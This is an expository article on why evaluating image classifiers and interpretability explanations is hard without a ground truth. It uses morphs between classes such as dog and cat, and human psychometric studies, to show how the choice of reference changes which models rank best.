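# Evaluating interpretability tools when there is no ground truth, as with objects morphed between classes

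## What it takes to score a model or an explanation

Interpretability tools are software and methods that help people see how a machine-learning model responds to its inputs or why it gave a particular output. Researchers try to score these tools to find out whether they work. To do so, they need a reference answer, or ground truth, which is an independently known correct answer against which they can check an output or an explanation. Nobody has such an answer for many of the inputs that people would like to study with these tools.

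*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web application in which a user changes a three-dimensional scene with sliders and watches how an image-recognition network responds. The user can, for example, morph a dog into a cat. Anyone can check the network's answer at either end of the morph. In the middle, the network still returns an answer, perhaps a breed of dog with a probability, but the picture does not settle which label that answer should be scored against. Machine-learning researchers who tried Perturber found it particularly valuable for cases like this, and Sietzen and colleagues add that assessing such cases quantitatively would require studies with human subjects.

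That is true of labeling the picture, but human opinion is the wrong reference for judging explanations of why the network answered as it did.

### The network and the tools

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The standard classifier in Perturber, Inception-V1, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The softmax formula converts the logits, which can take any value, into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit of class k. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If dog and cat were the only classes, a dog logit one unit above the cat logit would give "dog" a probability of 0.73, and equal logits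 would give each class 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1 even if the picture shows nothing on the list, so a high probability is no evidence that any of the listed classes is correct.

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that match the labels, usually on images the developers kept out of training. Accuracy is still usable under many perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input such as blur, rotation or a new background, because a blurred dog is still a dog. When Sietzen and colleagues removed the texture from their 3D dog, the standard network's top answer became "piggy bank", a clear mistake. An adversarially trained version of the network still answered with a dog breed, Siberian Husky. Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes computed to cause errors. Morphing is also a perturbation, but it changes the property that the label names.

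Two common forms of explanation for such networks are attribution and feature visualization. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution as giving each input feature a score for its importance. In an image the features are pixels, and tools usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. The scores concern the network's response to that image only. Feature visualization concerns what one unit of the network, such as a single neuron, is sensitive to in general. It synthesises an image that strongly activates the unit. The usual procedure, described in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is to compute how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. This finds a local maximum, so the result may be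 only one of many images that strongly activate the unit.

### Three questions and their references

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) separates the evaluation of a model from the evaluation of its explanations. Among the properties of an explanation, it distinguishes fidelity to the model from usefulness to people. For an image halfway between two classes, we can therefore ask whether the network's answer is right, whether an explanation describes the network, and whether the explanation helps anyone.

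Checking whether an answer is right requires a correct label, and people supply the labels. Most data sets record one label per image, which hides how often people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight classifiers with the votes in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with labels from 51 people. The voters were unanimous on 35.7% of the images and the networks on 83.5%. On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks agreed while the people did not, and the people's votes tended to split between related classes, such as cat and dog. A single dissenting vote counts as a split here, so many of these images are probably not very ambiguous. But the networks' uncertainty also had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement, across this set and one of facial expressions. Confident agreement among networks therefore cannot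 replace a missing label. One person's label may not be stable either. In a labelling study in *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants who saw an image a second time changed their label in 17% of cases.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Judging faithfulness requires knowing what the model computes. The paper's main case is consumer credit, where a US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the lender's model rejected an applicant because of a short credit history but the notice lists low income, the notice is unfaithful, even if refusing the loan was the right decision.

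In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that evaluators should keep correct labels out of faithfulness tests, because an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. The same reasoning applies to an image with no correct label, such as a dog morphed halfway into another animal. The network still performs a definite calculation on the pixels, so blurring the ears either lowers the dog logit or does not, whatever people would call the animal. An attribution that ranks the ears first has to fit that result.

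Even when we know a model's calculation, it can be unclear which explanation is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. It can also be unclear what counts as influence. Haufe and colleagues show this with a model that has to predict a quantity Y from two inputs, X1 and X2. X2 has nothing to do with Y, and X1 equals Y − X2. The best linear model adds the two inputs, which gives exactly Y.

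It is hard to say whether this model "uses" X2. For example, when Y = 1 and X2 = 2, X1 is −1. If X2 had actually been 5, X1 would have been −4 and the output would still have been 1. But if someone changes only the X2 entry to 5 and leaves X1 at −1, the output rises to 4. An attribution that gives X2 no importance fits how the output varies across real cases, while one that weights the two inputs equally fits the model's arithmetic. People who know exactly how the model works can still disagree about which attribution is right until they say what they want the explanation for.

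Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the problem formally before they design a method. Shanklin and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness as a shared requirement that has not been fully specified, and they show that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, lists as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. So for an image morphed halfway between two classes, there is a fact about what the network computed, but evaluators have to choose which aspect of it an explanation should capture.

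To score an explanation's usefulness, researchers have to measure a human outcome, such as how often people decide correctly with the explanation and without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define an explanation's "behavioral value" as the causal effect of giving it to decision-makers, such as a physician who has a chest X-ray and a model's risk score and must choose whether to order a biopsy. They also prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the output cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, since it adds no information. Any benefit from such an explanation comes from helping real people use information in the input that they would otherwise miss, so researchers have to look for the benefit there.

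Studies have often failed to find that explanations help people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. Guo and colleagues note that explanations did not significantly improve decisions in those studies. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), even explanations that were correct by construction helped only some participants. Asking people whether they are satisfied is a poor substitute for measuring what they can do, because most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports.

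Most researchers do not measure a human outcome. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found tests with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. They filtered papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, which probably misses many studies. An earlier survey they cite found evaluations with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. The true share may well be closer to that, but even then most papers would leave usefulness untested.

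### When evaluators use the wrong reference

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that many authors conflate how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is. They illustrate the danger with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system than without it, since they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. The system would therefore score well on a test of user performance, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

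Feature visualization is a less contrived case. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well synthesised images help people predict a network's activations. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but natural images that strongly activate the same part of the network helped them more. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes a synthesised "cat" image along much the same path as photographs of cats, as it should if the image explains how the network handles cats. They found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks largely do not. The two results are compatible because people can get useful hints about part of a network from an image that the network handles quite differently from a photograph.

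People who are good at supplying labels may still be unable to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg write, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Someone who looks at a picture morphed halfway between two classes and points to the muzzle is reporting what a person would go by, but the network may have relied on the fur or the background.

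Expert explanations are an imperfect reference for scoring a tool. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an automated tool's explanations of language models with those published by experts, then examined the disagreements. Earlier researchers had described one component of a small model as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. Across 150 samples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The description came from work on one narrow task, which may account for part of the gap, but a tool that disagreed with it would have lost marks even though it was right about most of the new text. Haklay and colleagues add that equally valid explanations can differ in their level of abstraction, so a tool and an expert can disagree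 without either being wrong.

### Kinds of evaluation

Researchers commonly sort evaluations using the scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, which costs less and allows more participants. In forward simulation, for example, people use an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the proxy. The scheme classifies evaluations by who takes part and what task they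 do, but it doesn't specify which reference an evaluation needs. For example, a score computed without people might measure faithfulness or only brevity.

Computed scores are attractive partly because machine learning developed around benchmarks. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, says in its chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that doing a doctorate in the subject can be annoying because colleagues expect an evaluation on real data against a ground truth, as they would for a prediction model. For explanations, "there is no ground truth in real-world data". Molnar thinks the closest researchers can get is to generate something like a ground truth with simulated data.

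## Why a morphed object has no correct label

### Perturber and its dog–cat grid

Perturber runs entirely in a web browser. The user starts from a 3D model of a dog or a vehicle, or uploads another. Sietzen and colleagues built in more than 20 kinds of change, which the user can combine. Some change the scene, for example by turning the camera, replacing the background or removing the object's texture. Others change the finished picture, for example by suppressing fine detail or cutting it into squares and shuffling them. The user can also morph the object's shape, from dog to cat or from fire engine to race car.

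As a slider moves, the browser draws the scene as a flat picture, passes it through the network and updates two displays. One lists the network's five highest-scoring classes. The other shows selected neurons, each with its feature visualization and an activation map, which colours the picture red where the neuron responds strongly and blue where its activation is negative. Sietzen and colleagues first tried Grad-CAM, an attribution method, but chose activation maps because these need only the network's ordinary forward calculation, which is fast enough to keep up with the sliders. A user can also run two versions of a network side by side.

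Photographs of dogs and cats differ in many ways at once, but in a 3D scene the user can change one property at a time. Sietzen and colleagues used this to vary the animal's shape and texture separately, and they arranged the results in a grid. Shape changes from dog on the left to cat on the right, and texture from dog at the bottom to cat at the top. The bottom-left picture is an ordinary dog and the top-right one is an ordinary cat. The bottom-right picture has a cat's shape with a dog's coat, and the top-left one has a dog's shape with a cat's coat.

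Changing only the texture could make the standard network answer with a cat breed, but changing only the shape never did, even when the outline was fully a cat's. Cat breeds appeared among the network's top five answers only in the grid's top row, where the coat was the cat's. Sietzen and colleagues call this a first indicator that the network is much more sensitive to texture than to shape. One pair of animals can't support a much stronger claim, but controlled experiments on conflicts between texture and shape gave similar results.

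The top answer is also a crude measure here. Ninety of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so the network can split its probability for "dog" among many labels. Suppose it gave 30% to Siamese cat and 10% to each of seven dog breeds. Its top answer would be a cat, even though it gave dogs 70% in total. It is better to add up the probabilities of all the dog breeds and all the cat breeds and compare the totals.

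The finding about texture doesn't depend on labels, because it concerns only how the network's answers change. But we can say the network was wrong to call the dog with the cat's coat a cat only if we know what the picture shows.

### The assumption behind ordinary robustness tests

A robustness test changes an input and checks whether the model still gets it right. Testers usually don't relabel the changed input because they assume the original label still applies. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) states this assumption formally for questions about images. A set of changes is label-preserving if the true answer for the original image stays correct after any change in the set. Its examples include masking the background, adjusting the brightness and rotating the image slightly.

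Software engineers use the same idea in metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester runs the system on one input, transforms the input, runs the system again and reports a failure if the two outputs don't have the expected relation. A single relation can be used for millions of tests without any labelled examples. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies this method to image search engines, using the relation that an altered query picture should bring up results from the same category as the original.

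These methods avoid the need for new labels only if the changes preserve the original ones, and some researchers check this with people. For *INFACT* (2026), a test set of questions about videos, three annotators judged 200 altered examples for each kind of change. The original answer still held in at least 99.5% of cases for most kinds of change, and in 94.5% for inserted misleading captions. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) identifies only two ways to rule out wrong labels completely when changes to a picture are large. Researchers can use only changes that cannot alter the true class, which is very limiting, or have people label the results.

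Blur and rotation can also go too far, but not in the same way as a morph. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) observes that the usual transformations almost never turn a plane into a car, though they may often turn it into an unrecognisable "garbage" image. A tester can avoid this by limiting how far the image is changed. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) limits its tests to the range of change that people tolerate, and none of the 13 classifiers it tested on recognising cars met its requirements with 95% confidence. The same limit would remove the middle of a morph series, which is the part people want to know about.

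The morph parameter, α, measures how far an image is along the morph, from 0 (the dog) to 1 (the cat). Somewhere in between, "dog" stops being the correct answer, but the program that generates the images contains no information about where. A network that switches to "cat" at α = 0.4 has switched too early if the images show a dog up to 0.6, and too late if they stop showing one at 0.3.

There may be no single point where one animal becomes the other, since images in the middle of the morph may show neither. The boundary is even harder to place in the grid of shape and texture, because the amount of cat shape needed to make the animal a cat may depend on its coat. The unknown boundary is therefore a line across the grid.

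### Three substitutes for the missing label

One option is to label each picture by its nearer endpoint, as a dog below α = 0.5 and a cat above it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, used this rule to train two monkeys to sort cat–dog morphs. They gave a reward or a time-out at random for pictures exactly at the midpoint, and left those pictures out of the monkeys' scores. The rule works well there because the experiment is about learning a category, which the experimenters are entitled to define. A network trained on photographs never learned this rule, so breaking it isn't evidence that the network is faulty.

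The midpoint also depends on how someone chose to number the pictures. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, an earlier study with monkeys, describes its scale from 0% to 100% dog as "arbitrary". If we renumber every picture in a morph with β = α², the pictures and their order stay the same, and the endpoints are still 0 and 1. But the picture at α = 0.6 is now at 0.36, so its nearer endpoint has changed from cat to dog. Nobody can say which numbering is right without already knowing where dogs end and cats begin. And in the shape and texture grid, the dog with the cat's coat is equally far from both endpoints, so labelling by the nearer endpoint gives it no label.

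A second option is to use α as a soft label, which divides its weight between classes. A picture at α = 0.3 would then count as 30% cat and 70% dog. This avoids an abrupt change at the midpoint, but it still depends on the numbering and also assumes that the correct answer changes at a constant rate. That assumption is doubtful because, according to *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Natural Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024), the steps of a morph mainly follow low-level physical features of the images, and the pictures in between can be unclear in meaning. For example, moving an ear by the same amount at each step may not make the animal more cat-like by the same amount.

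The training method mixup uses a similar soft label. It blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed such blends to 81 people, told them which two classes each blend combined, and asked them to estimate the proportions. The typical estimate for an equal blend was close to 50/50, but over the full range the estimates followed an S-shape instead of a straight line. Estimates for single images could also be far off, as when people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. These results may not carry over to a solid object that changes shape, because pixel blends look rather like double exposures, but they show that the proportion used to make an image can differ greatly from the proportion people see in it.

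A soft label of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It could mean that half of all people would say "cat", that each person would be undecided, or that the animal has half of a cat's features. These meanings are not equivalent, since everyone might agree that a picture shows an animal with half of a cat's features and also agree that it is not a cat. A soft label also can't record how confident people are. Collins and colleagues asked participants for this separately, and average confidence fell from 0.79 for the most lopsided blends to 0.63 for the equal ones.

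The third substitute is the label people give the picture. It is easier to justify than the other two, because "dog" and "cat" are everyday words and a rendered animal has no ancestry that could prove its viewers wrong. It also doesn't assume that the boundary lies in the middle of the morph. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* that neither people's boundaries nor classifiers' necessarily lie there.

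How people label a morph depends on the options they are given. Many experiments force a choice between two classes. The labelling form in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* also let people answer that a picture showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. Suppose 20 people out of 100 call a morph a dog, 20 call it a cat and 60 find it unclear. If those 60 then have to choose and split evenly, the result is 50% cat, the same as for a picture that half the people firmly call a cat and half firmly call a dog. A network's softmax output has no "unclear" option either, so it will match forced-choice answers better, whether or not the forced choice was the better question. A high score against human answers means the network's labels match people's, which is the purpose of a photo-labelling network but may not be what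 every user needs.

### How the reference can reverse a ranking

These differences matter because the evaluator's choice of substitute can change which model comes out ahead, as an invented example shows. Two models are given the same morph at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Model A gives "cat" probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Model B gives 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so its output stays close to "dog" for longer and then changes quickly. The error is the average absolute difference between a model's output and the reference.

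| Reference values for "cat" | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| α itself: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Moderately steep: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Steep: 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Nearer endpoint, midpoint left out: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

A matches α exactly, while B is off by 0.2 at two of the five points, for an average error of 0.08. The errors swap when the steep curve is the reference. For any reference that is symmetric about the midpoint, the ranking depends only on whether the correct value at α = 0.25 is above or below 0.15. Testing the models on more pictures would make the two error estimates more precise, but it would not determine that correct value.

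Scoring only each model's preferred class doesn't help, because it hides the difference between the models. Under the nearer-endpoint rule, both models are right on all four pictures that have a label, so they get the same score.

### What can be measured without people

Sietzen and colleagues claim that assessing a morph quantitatively requires human subjects. In their introduction, they claim only that researchers cannot determine a network's performance fully automatically once the correct label is unclear to people. This narrower claim is right, as the example with A and B illustrates, but the broader one goes too far because researchers can measure a good deal about how a network behaves on a morph from its outputs alone. Sietzen and colleagues do something similar for rotation, using the network's output at one viewpoint as the reference for the others.

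One such quantity is the α at which the network switches between "dog" and "cat", where theQuantities being compared are the total probabilities for each animal. If there is only one switch, a program can find it by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten halvings narrow it down to about a thousandth of the morph. Researchers have to define what counts as a boundary. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), which presents a tool that searches for boundary images, requires the chosen classes to share all the probability equally, so two classes would get 0.5 each. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) requires only that two classes tie for first place. In a network with 1,000 classes, a dog breed and a cat breed could tie for first at 0.2 each, which would count as a boundary under the second definition but not the first.

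Researchers can also measure how sharply each model switches. Model B goes from 0.05 to 0.95 over half of the morph, while model A takes nine-tenths of it if its output is a straight line between the tested points. Researchers can look for the same effect in a network's internal activity. *Categorical Perception* (2020) fed a small network a series of images morphing from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9 and measured how far apart neighbouring images were in that activity. Before training, the distances were fairly even. After training, they peaked at the boundary where the network's classification changed from one digit to the other.

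Only some of these measurements still hold when the morph is renumbered. If one model switches at an earlier picture than another, it does so under any numbering that keeps the pictures in order. Comparisons of sharpness are only safe between models that switch at the same picture, because renumbering can otherwise reverse them. Suppose one model's curve has a slope of 2 where it switches, at α = 0.2, and another's has a slope of 3 where it switches, at α = 0.8. Renumbering with β = α² changes the slopes to 5 and about 1.9, so the model that had the gentler switch now has the steeper one.

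A similar problem arises with image generators that gradually turn noise into a picture. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) used a classifier's cat-versus-dog score to find the noise level at which cat and dog pictures separate. Squashing the scores would move every such transition, by a median factor of 4.5. But the order in which different pairs of classes separated was nearly the same with a very different classifier (correlation 0.96). In both settings, the order is more trustworthy than the exact position.

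Researchers can also check whether a network reverses, for example by going from dog to cat, back to dog and then to cat again. A binary search can miss this, so they need to test many closely spaced pictures. Reversals occur on simpler paths. *Neural Expansion* (2026) blended pairs of handwritten digits of the same class, such as two sixes, in small steps and measured how far the network's first answer lasted. On some paths the answer never changed, and on others it passed through several classes. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* found that networks can leave the correct class and return to it on the direct path between two dissimilar photographs of the same class. Even on these paths, the label is certain only at the ends, because a blend of two differently shaped sixes may not look like a six.

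A reversal, where a network returns to an earlier answer as the morph progresses, comes closest to revealing an error without a label. Suppose a network answers dog, cat, dog, cat at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the correct answer changes exactly once, at least one of these four answers is wrong, wherever the change occurs. A single change is plausible for many morphs but not guaranteed, since an animal halfway between a dog and a cat might look like a fox.

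A network that reverses can still be more accurate than one that doesn't. If the true label changes just after α = 0.2, this network makes one mistake, while a second network that answers "dog" at all four points never reverses but makes three.

Finally, researchers can measure how much two models differ by running both on the same pictures and either comparing the outputs directly or counting how often the models choose the same class. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) adapts a comparison of this kind, which it credits to Somepalli and colleagues, to track how a layer of one network changes during training. For models A and B, the average difference in output is 0.08, the same as B's error against the straight line and A's error against the steep curve. Researchers can measure this difference without choosing a reference, but they need one to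 decide which model is wrong.

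## Measuring where people place the boundary

A study with human subjects can supply the missing reference. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates perception to measurable properties of a stimulus, collect many answers across the series and estimate where they switch from one class to the other. They need many answers because people may disagree about what the halfway picture shows, and the same person may answer differently next time.

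### Forced choice and the psychometric function

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, a participant briefly sees one picture and has to pick one of two labels, such as "dog" or "cat". The experimenter chooses a few values of α in advance and shows pictures at each value many times, in random order. If the pictures came in order of α, a participant who had said "dog" several times in a row might keep saying it out of habit.

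Suppose one person sees 20 pictures at each of five values of α, from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and answers "cat" 1, 4, 11, 17 and 19 times. The experimenter fits a smooth curve to these shares. This curve is the psychometric function, which gives the probability of one response as the stimulus changes step by step. A common choice is the logistic form:

P("cat" at α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

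The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the value of α at which the person gives each answer half the time. When α equals the PSE, the exponential is 1 and the whole expression equals 0.5, whatever the values of β and λ. β sets how steep the curve is, and the curve's slope at the PSE is (1 − 2λ)β/4. λ accounts for slips, such as looking away or pressing the wrong key on a few trials, which keep the response rate from quite reaching 0% or 100%. Without λ, these slips would make the change from one answer to the other look more gradual than it is.

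With λ set to 0, the curve that best fits the invented answers has a PSE of about 0.49 and a β of about 15. Its slope at the boundary is just under 4, so moving α by 0.01 there changes the chance of a "cat" answer by nearly four percentage points. With only 100 answers, the PSE has a standard error of about 0.02, so the person's true boundary could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.53.

An evaluator can use the PSE to divide the series into pictures that count as dogs and pictures that count as cats. They can also use the whole curve as a soft label, where a value of 0.5 means that half of the forced answers were "cat".

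### Ducks, rabbits and eight classifiers

Hu and colleagues used this method to compare people with image classifiers. They made their pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that converts a written description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and generates an image from it. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit", with weight 1 − α on the duck and α on the rabbit, so α here measures the mixture of the descriptions, not how far a shape has moved. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the description steers the picture. Five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six guidance scales from 2.5 to 15 and ten random starting points, or seeds, gave 300 pictures.

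Twenty people saw each picture once, for 500 milliseconds, and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". They took part on their own devices, including phones. The researchers excluded one person whose responses looked unrealistic. For each of the other 19, they fitted a separate curve to about 50 answers at each guidance scale, then averaged the results.

Hu and colleagues had to convert each classifier's probabilities for 1,000 classes into a choice between two answers before they could apply the same analysis. ImageNet has two duck labels and three rabbit labels. For each picture, they averaged the classifier's probabilities within each group and divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They treated the result as the chance of answering "rabbit" and drew one random answer from it. They repeated the draws to simulate 19 participants for each classifier, then fitted curves to the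 simulated answers as they had for the people.

At every guidance scale, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people did. The paper measures the switch point as bias, defined as the PSE minus 0.5. Average human bias ranged from −0.006 to −0.031 across the guidance scales, and the classifiers' biases ranged from −0.036 to −0.138.

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the average human bias was −0.020, which puts the PSE at 0.480 (95% interval 0.464 to 0.493). The bias of one classifier, MobileNetV3-L, was −0.098, which puts its PSE at 0.402 (95% interval 0.391 to 0.412). A picture at α = 0.44 lies between the two boundaries, so most human answers should be "duck", while the classifier should favour "rabbit". If both curves had a β of 20 and no slips, people would answer "rabbit" 31% of the time and the classifier 68%.

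The study included no pictures at 0.44, so this prediction comes from the fitted curves. According to the curves, people and the classifier lean the same way at the nearest levels included, 0.4 and 0.5, although the classifier is almost evenly split at 0.4. A simple check would be to show people new pictures from between the two boundaries.

The difference has something to do with mixed pictures, because the classifiers could recognise generated animals when the descriptions weren't mixed. Hu and colleagues tested them on 120 pictures made from unmixed descriptions. Seven classifiers labelled all of them correctly and AlexNet, the oldest of the eight, missed one. However, the study can't separate the effect of the classifiers' training from peculiarities of the generated images.

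The researchers repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, using another 20 people and 300 pictures. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but it looks much weaker. At the lowest guidance scale, seven of the eight classifiers had boundaries closer to the midpoint than people's. At a scale of 7.5, the PSE was 0.495 for MobileNetV3-L and 0.501 for people, which is practically the same. AlexNet was biased towards "elephant" at every guidance scale. A network's boundary can evidently match people's for one pair of animals and not for another, so a study of ducks and rabbits can't replace one of dogs and cats.

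Describing a PSE's distance from 0.5 as "bias" can also mislead, because the image generator determines which picture falls at that midpoint. A PSE near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a person or classifier is accurate. Comparing people with a classifier on the same series doesn't depend on the midpoint or on how the pictures are numbered.

The result also depends on how researchers turn a classifier's output into an answer. Suppose a network gives 30% in total to the two duck labels and 30% to the three rabbit labels. Adding the probabilities makes this an even split, but averaging within each group gives "rabbit" a share of only 0.4. Had Hu and colleagues added instead of averaging, the classifiers would have switched to "rabbit" even earlier. Their method also ignores the probability assigned to other classes. A network that averages 0.2% on the rabbit labels and 0.1% on the duck labels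 counts as two-thirds "rabbit", even though nearly all of its probability is on other classes. People also had to choose between the two animals, so the study doesn't show which pictures looked like neither.

The random draws also differ from how a trained classifier works, since it normally gives the same output for the same picture. Simulating more participants would narrow the intervals around the classifier's PSE without adding information about the network. Because everyone responded to the same ten pictures at each setting, we can't tell from these data how far the boundaries would move with ten new pictures.

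Hu and colleagues also report that classifiers generally switch more sharply than people. The slopes behind this finding are harder to rely on, because some of the printed intervals don't contain their estimates, a problem the bias figures don't have. For people at a guidance scale of 7.5, for example, the paper gives a slope of 6.37 with a 95% interval from 4.379 to 5.904.

### Asking people for the proportions

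A forced choice produces a percentage only after many answers. Collins and colleagues asked 159 people about the mixture more directly, using the pixel-by-pixel blends of photographs from mixup training. The participants used several interfaces, so the study can show how much the result depends on how the question is asked.

Two of the interfaces asked people to find the halfway picture. In one, 45 participants stepped through a series of blends with the keyboard and stopped where the picture looked like an equal mixture. Because people could find the midpoint by counting steps, another 25 participants saw all 11 blends at once in shuffled order. Across 249 pairs of photographs, the average choice was close to the true midpoint under both methods. For 101 of the pairs, at least one version of the task put the halfway picture 0.15 or more from the true midpoint, but only nine pairs showed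 such a large shift in every version. Most of the large shifts therefore depended on the interface or on who used it. When people saw a pair again, their choices typically moved by 0.1, or one step.

In another interface, people estimated the proportions of a single blend. Their estimates followed a roughly S-shaped curve when plotted against the true proportions, changing fastest around the middle and more slowly near the ends. Average confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.63 as blends approached equal proportions, but this drop was smaller than the variation between people, whose confidence at the midpoint had a standard deviation of 0.20.

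The average curve also conceals large differences between images. Besides judging the bird–cat blend to be 99% bird, people judged an equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. A blend could have as few as two judges, so these figures may be unreliable. But a sharp, high-contrast photograph could plausibly dominate a faint one at equal weights. If so, the boundary depends on the two photographs as well as their classes, and an average over many bird–cat pairs would be a poor reference for any one pair.

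Telling people which two classes to expect restricts their answers much as a forced choice does. Collins and colleagues removed this restriction for eight more participants, who knew that the pictures were blends but not which classes they combined. Across 100 blends, 38.3% of the probability in the resulting labels went to classes other than the two in the blend. Some of that comes from the scoring rule, which spreads a little probability over any class a participant hasn't ruled out. The figure is rough because only two people labelled each picture, but it suggests that many blends look like something else entirely. A morph between two solid animals might cause less confusion, and an experimenter could check by letting some participants type whatever they see.

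Participants using the interfaces also guessed what other people would say, a technique meant to improve the quality of the answers. The results are therefore guesses about a consensus, which may differ from what the participants saw themselves.

Collins and colleagues then used the judgments as training labels and measured how well the trained networks predicted human votes on ordinary photographs, using cross-entropy, for which lower is better. Labels based on the true mixing proportions gave 1.65 and labels based on people's average estimates gave 1.78, so an average human estimate isn't automatically a better label than a formula. When the researchers also softened each label according to how unsure people were, the figure improved to 1.48. Softer labels may help whatever their source, so this doesn't prove that the confidence ratings were responsible.

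### What an average hides

A group's boundary may not match that of anyone in it. Suppose half the participants switch abruptly from "dog" to "cat" at α = 0.3 and the other half at 0.7. The pooled share of "cat" answers is 0% below 0.3, 50% between 0.3 and 0.7, and 100% above 0.7. A curve fitted to these shares has a PSE of 0.5 and a gentle slope, although everyone switches abruptly and nobody switches at 0.5. A network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.5 between 0.3 and 0.7 would match the pooled answers in that range but not the answers of any participant.

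Hu and colleagues fitted a curve to each person before averaging, which avoids the flatter slope that pooling produces. Their human PSE is still an average, and the interval around it measures uncertainty in that average rather than variation between people. If they calculated the interval from the spread among participants in the usual way, individual boundaries at a guidance scale of 7.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.03. MobileNetV3-L's boundary of 0.402 would then be unusual for a person, but not impossible. Publishing every participant's PSE would let readers check whether a network falls within the human range, which is a fairer test than whether it matches the mean.

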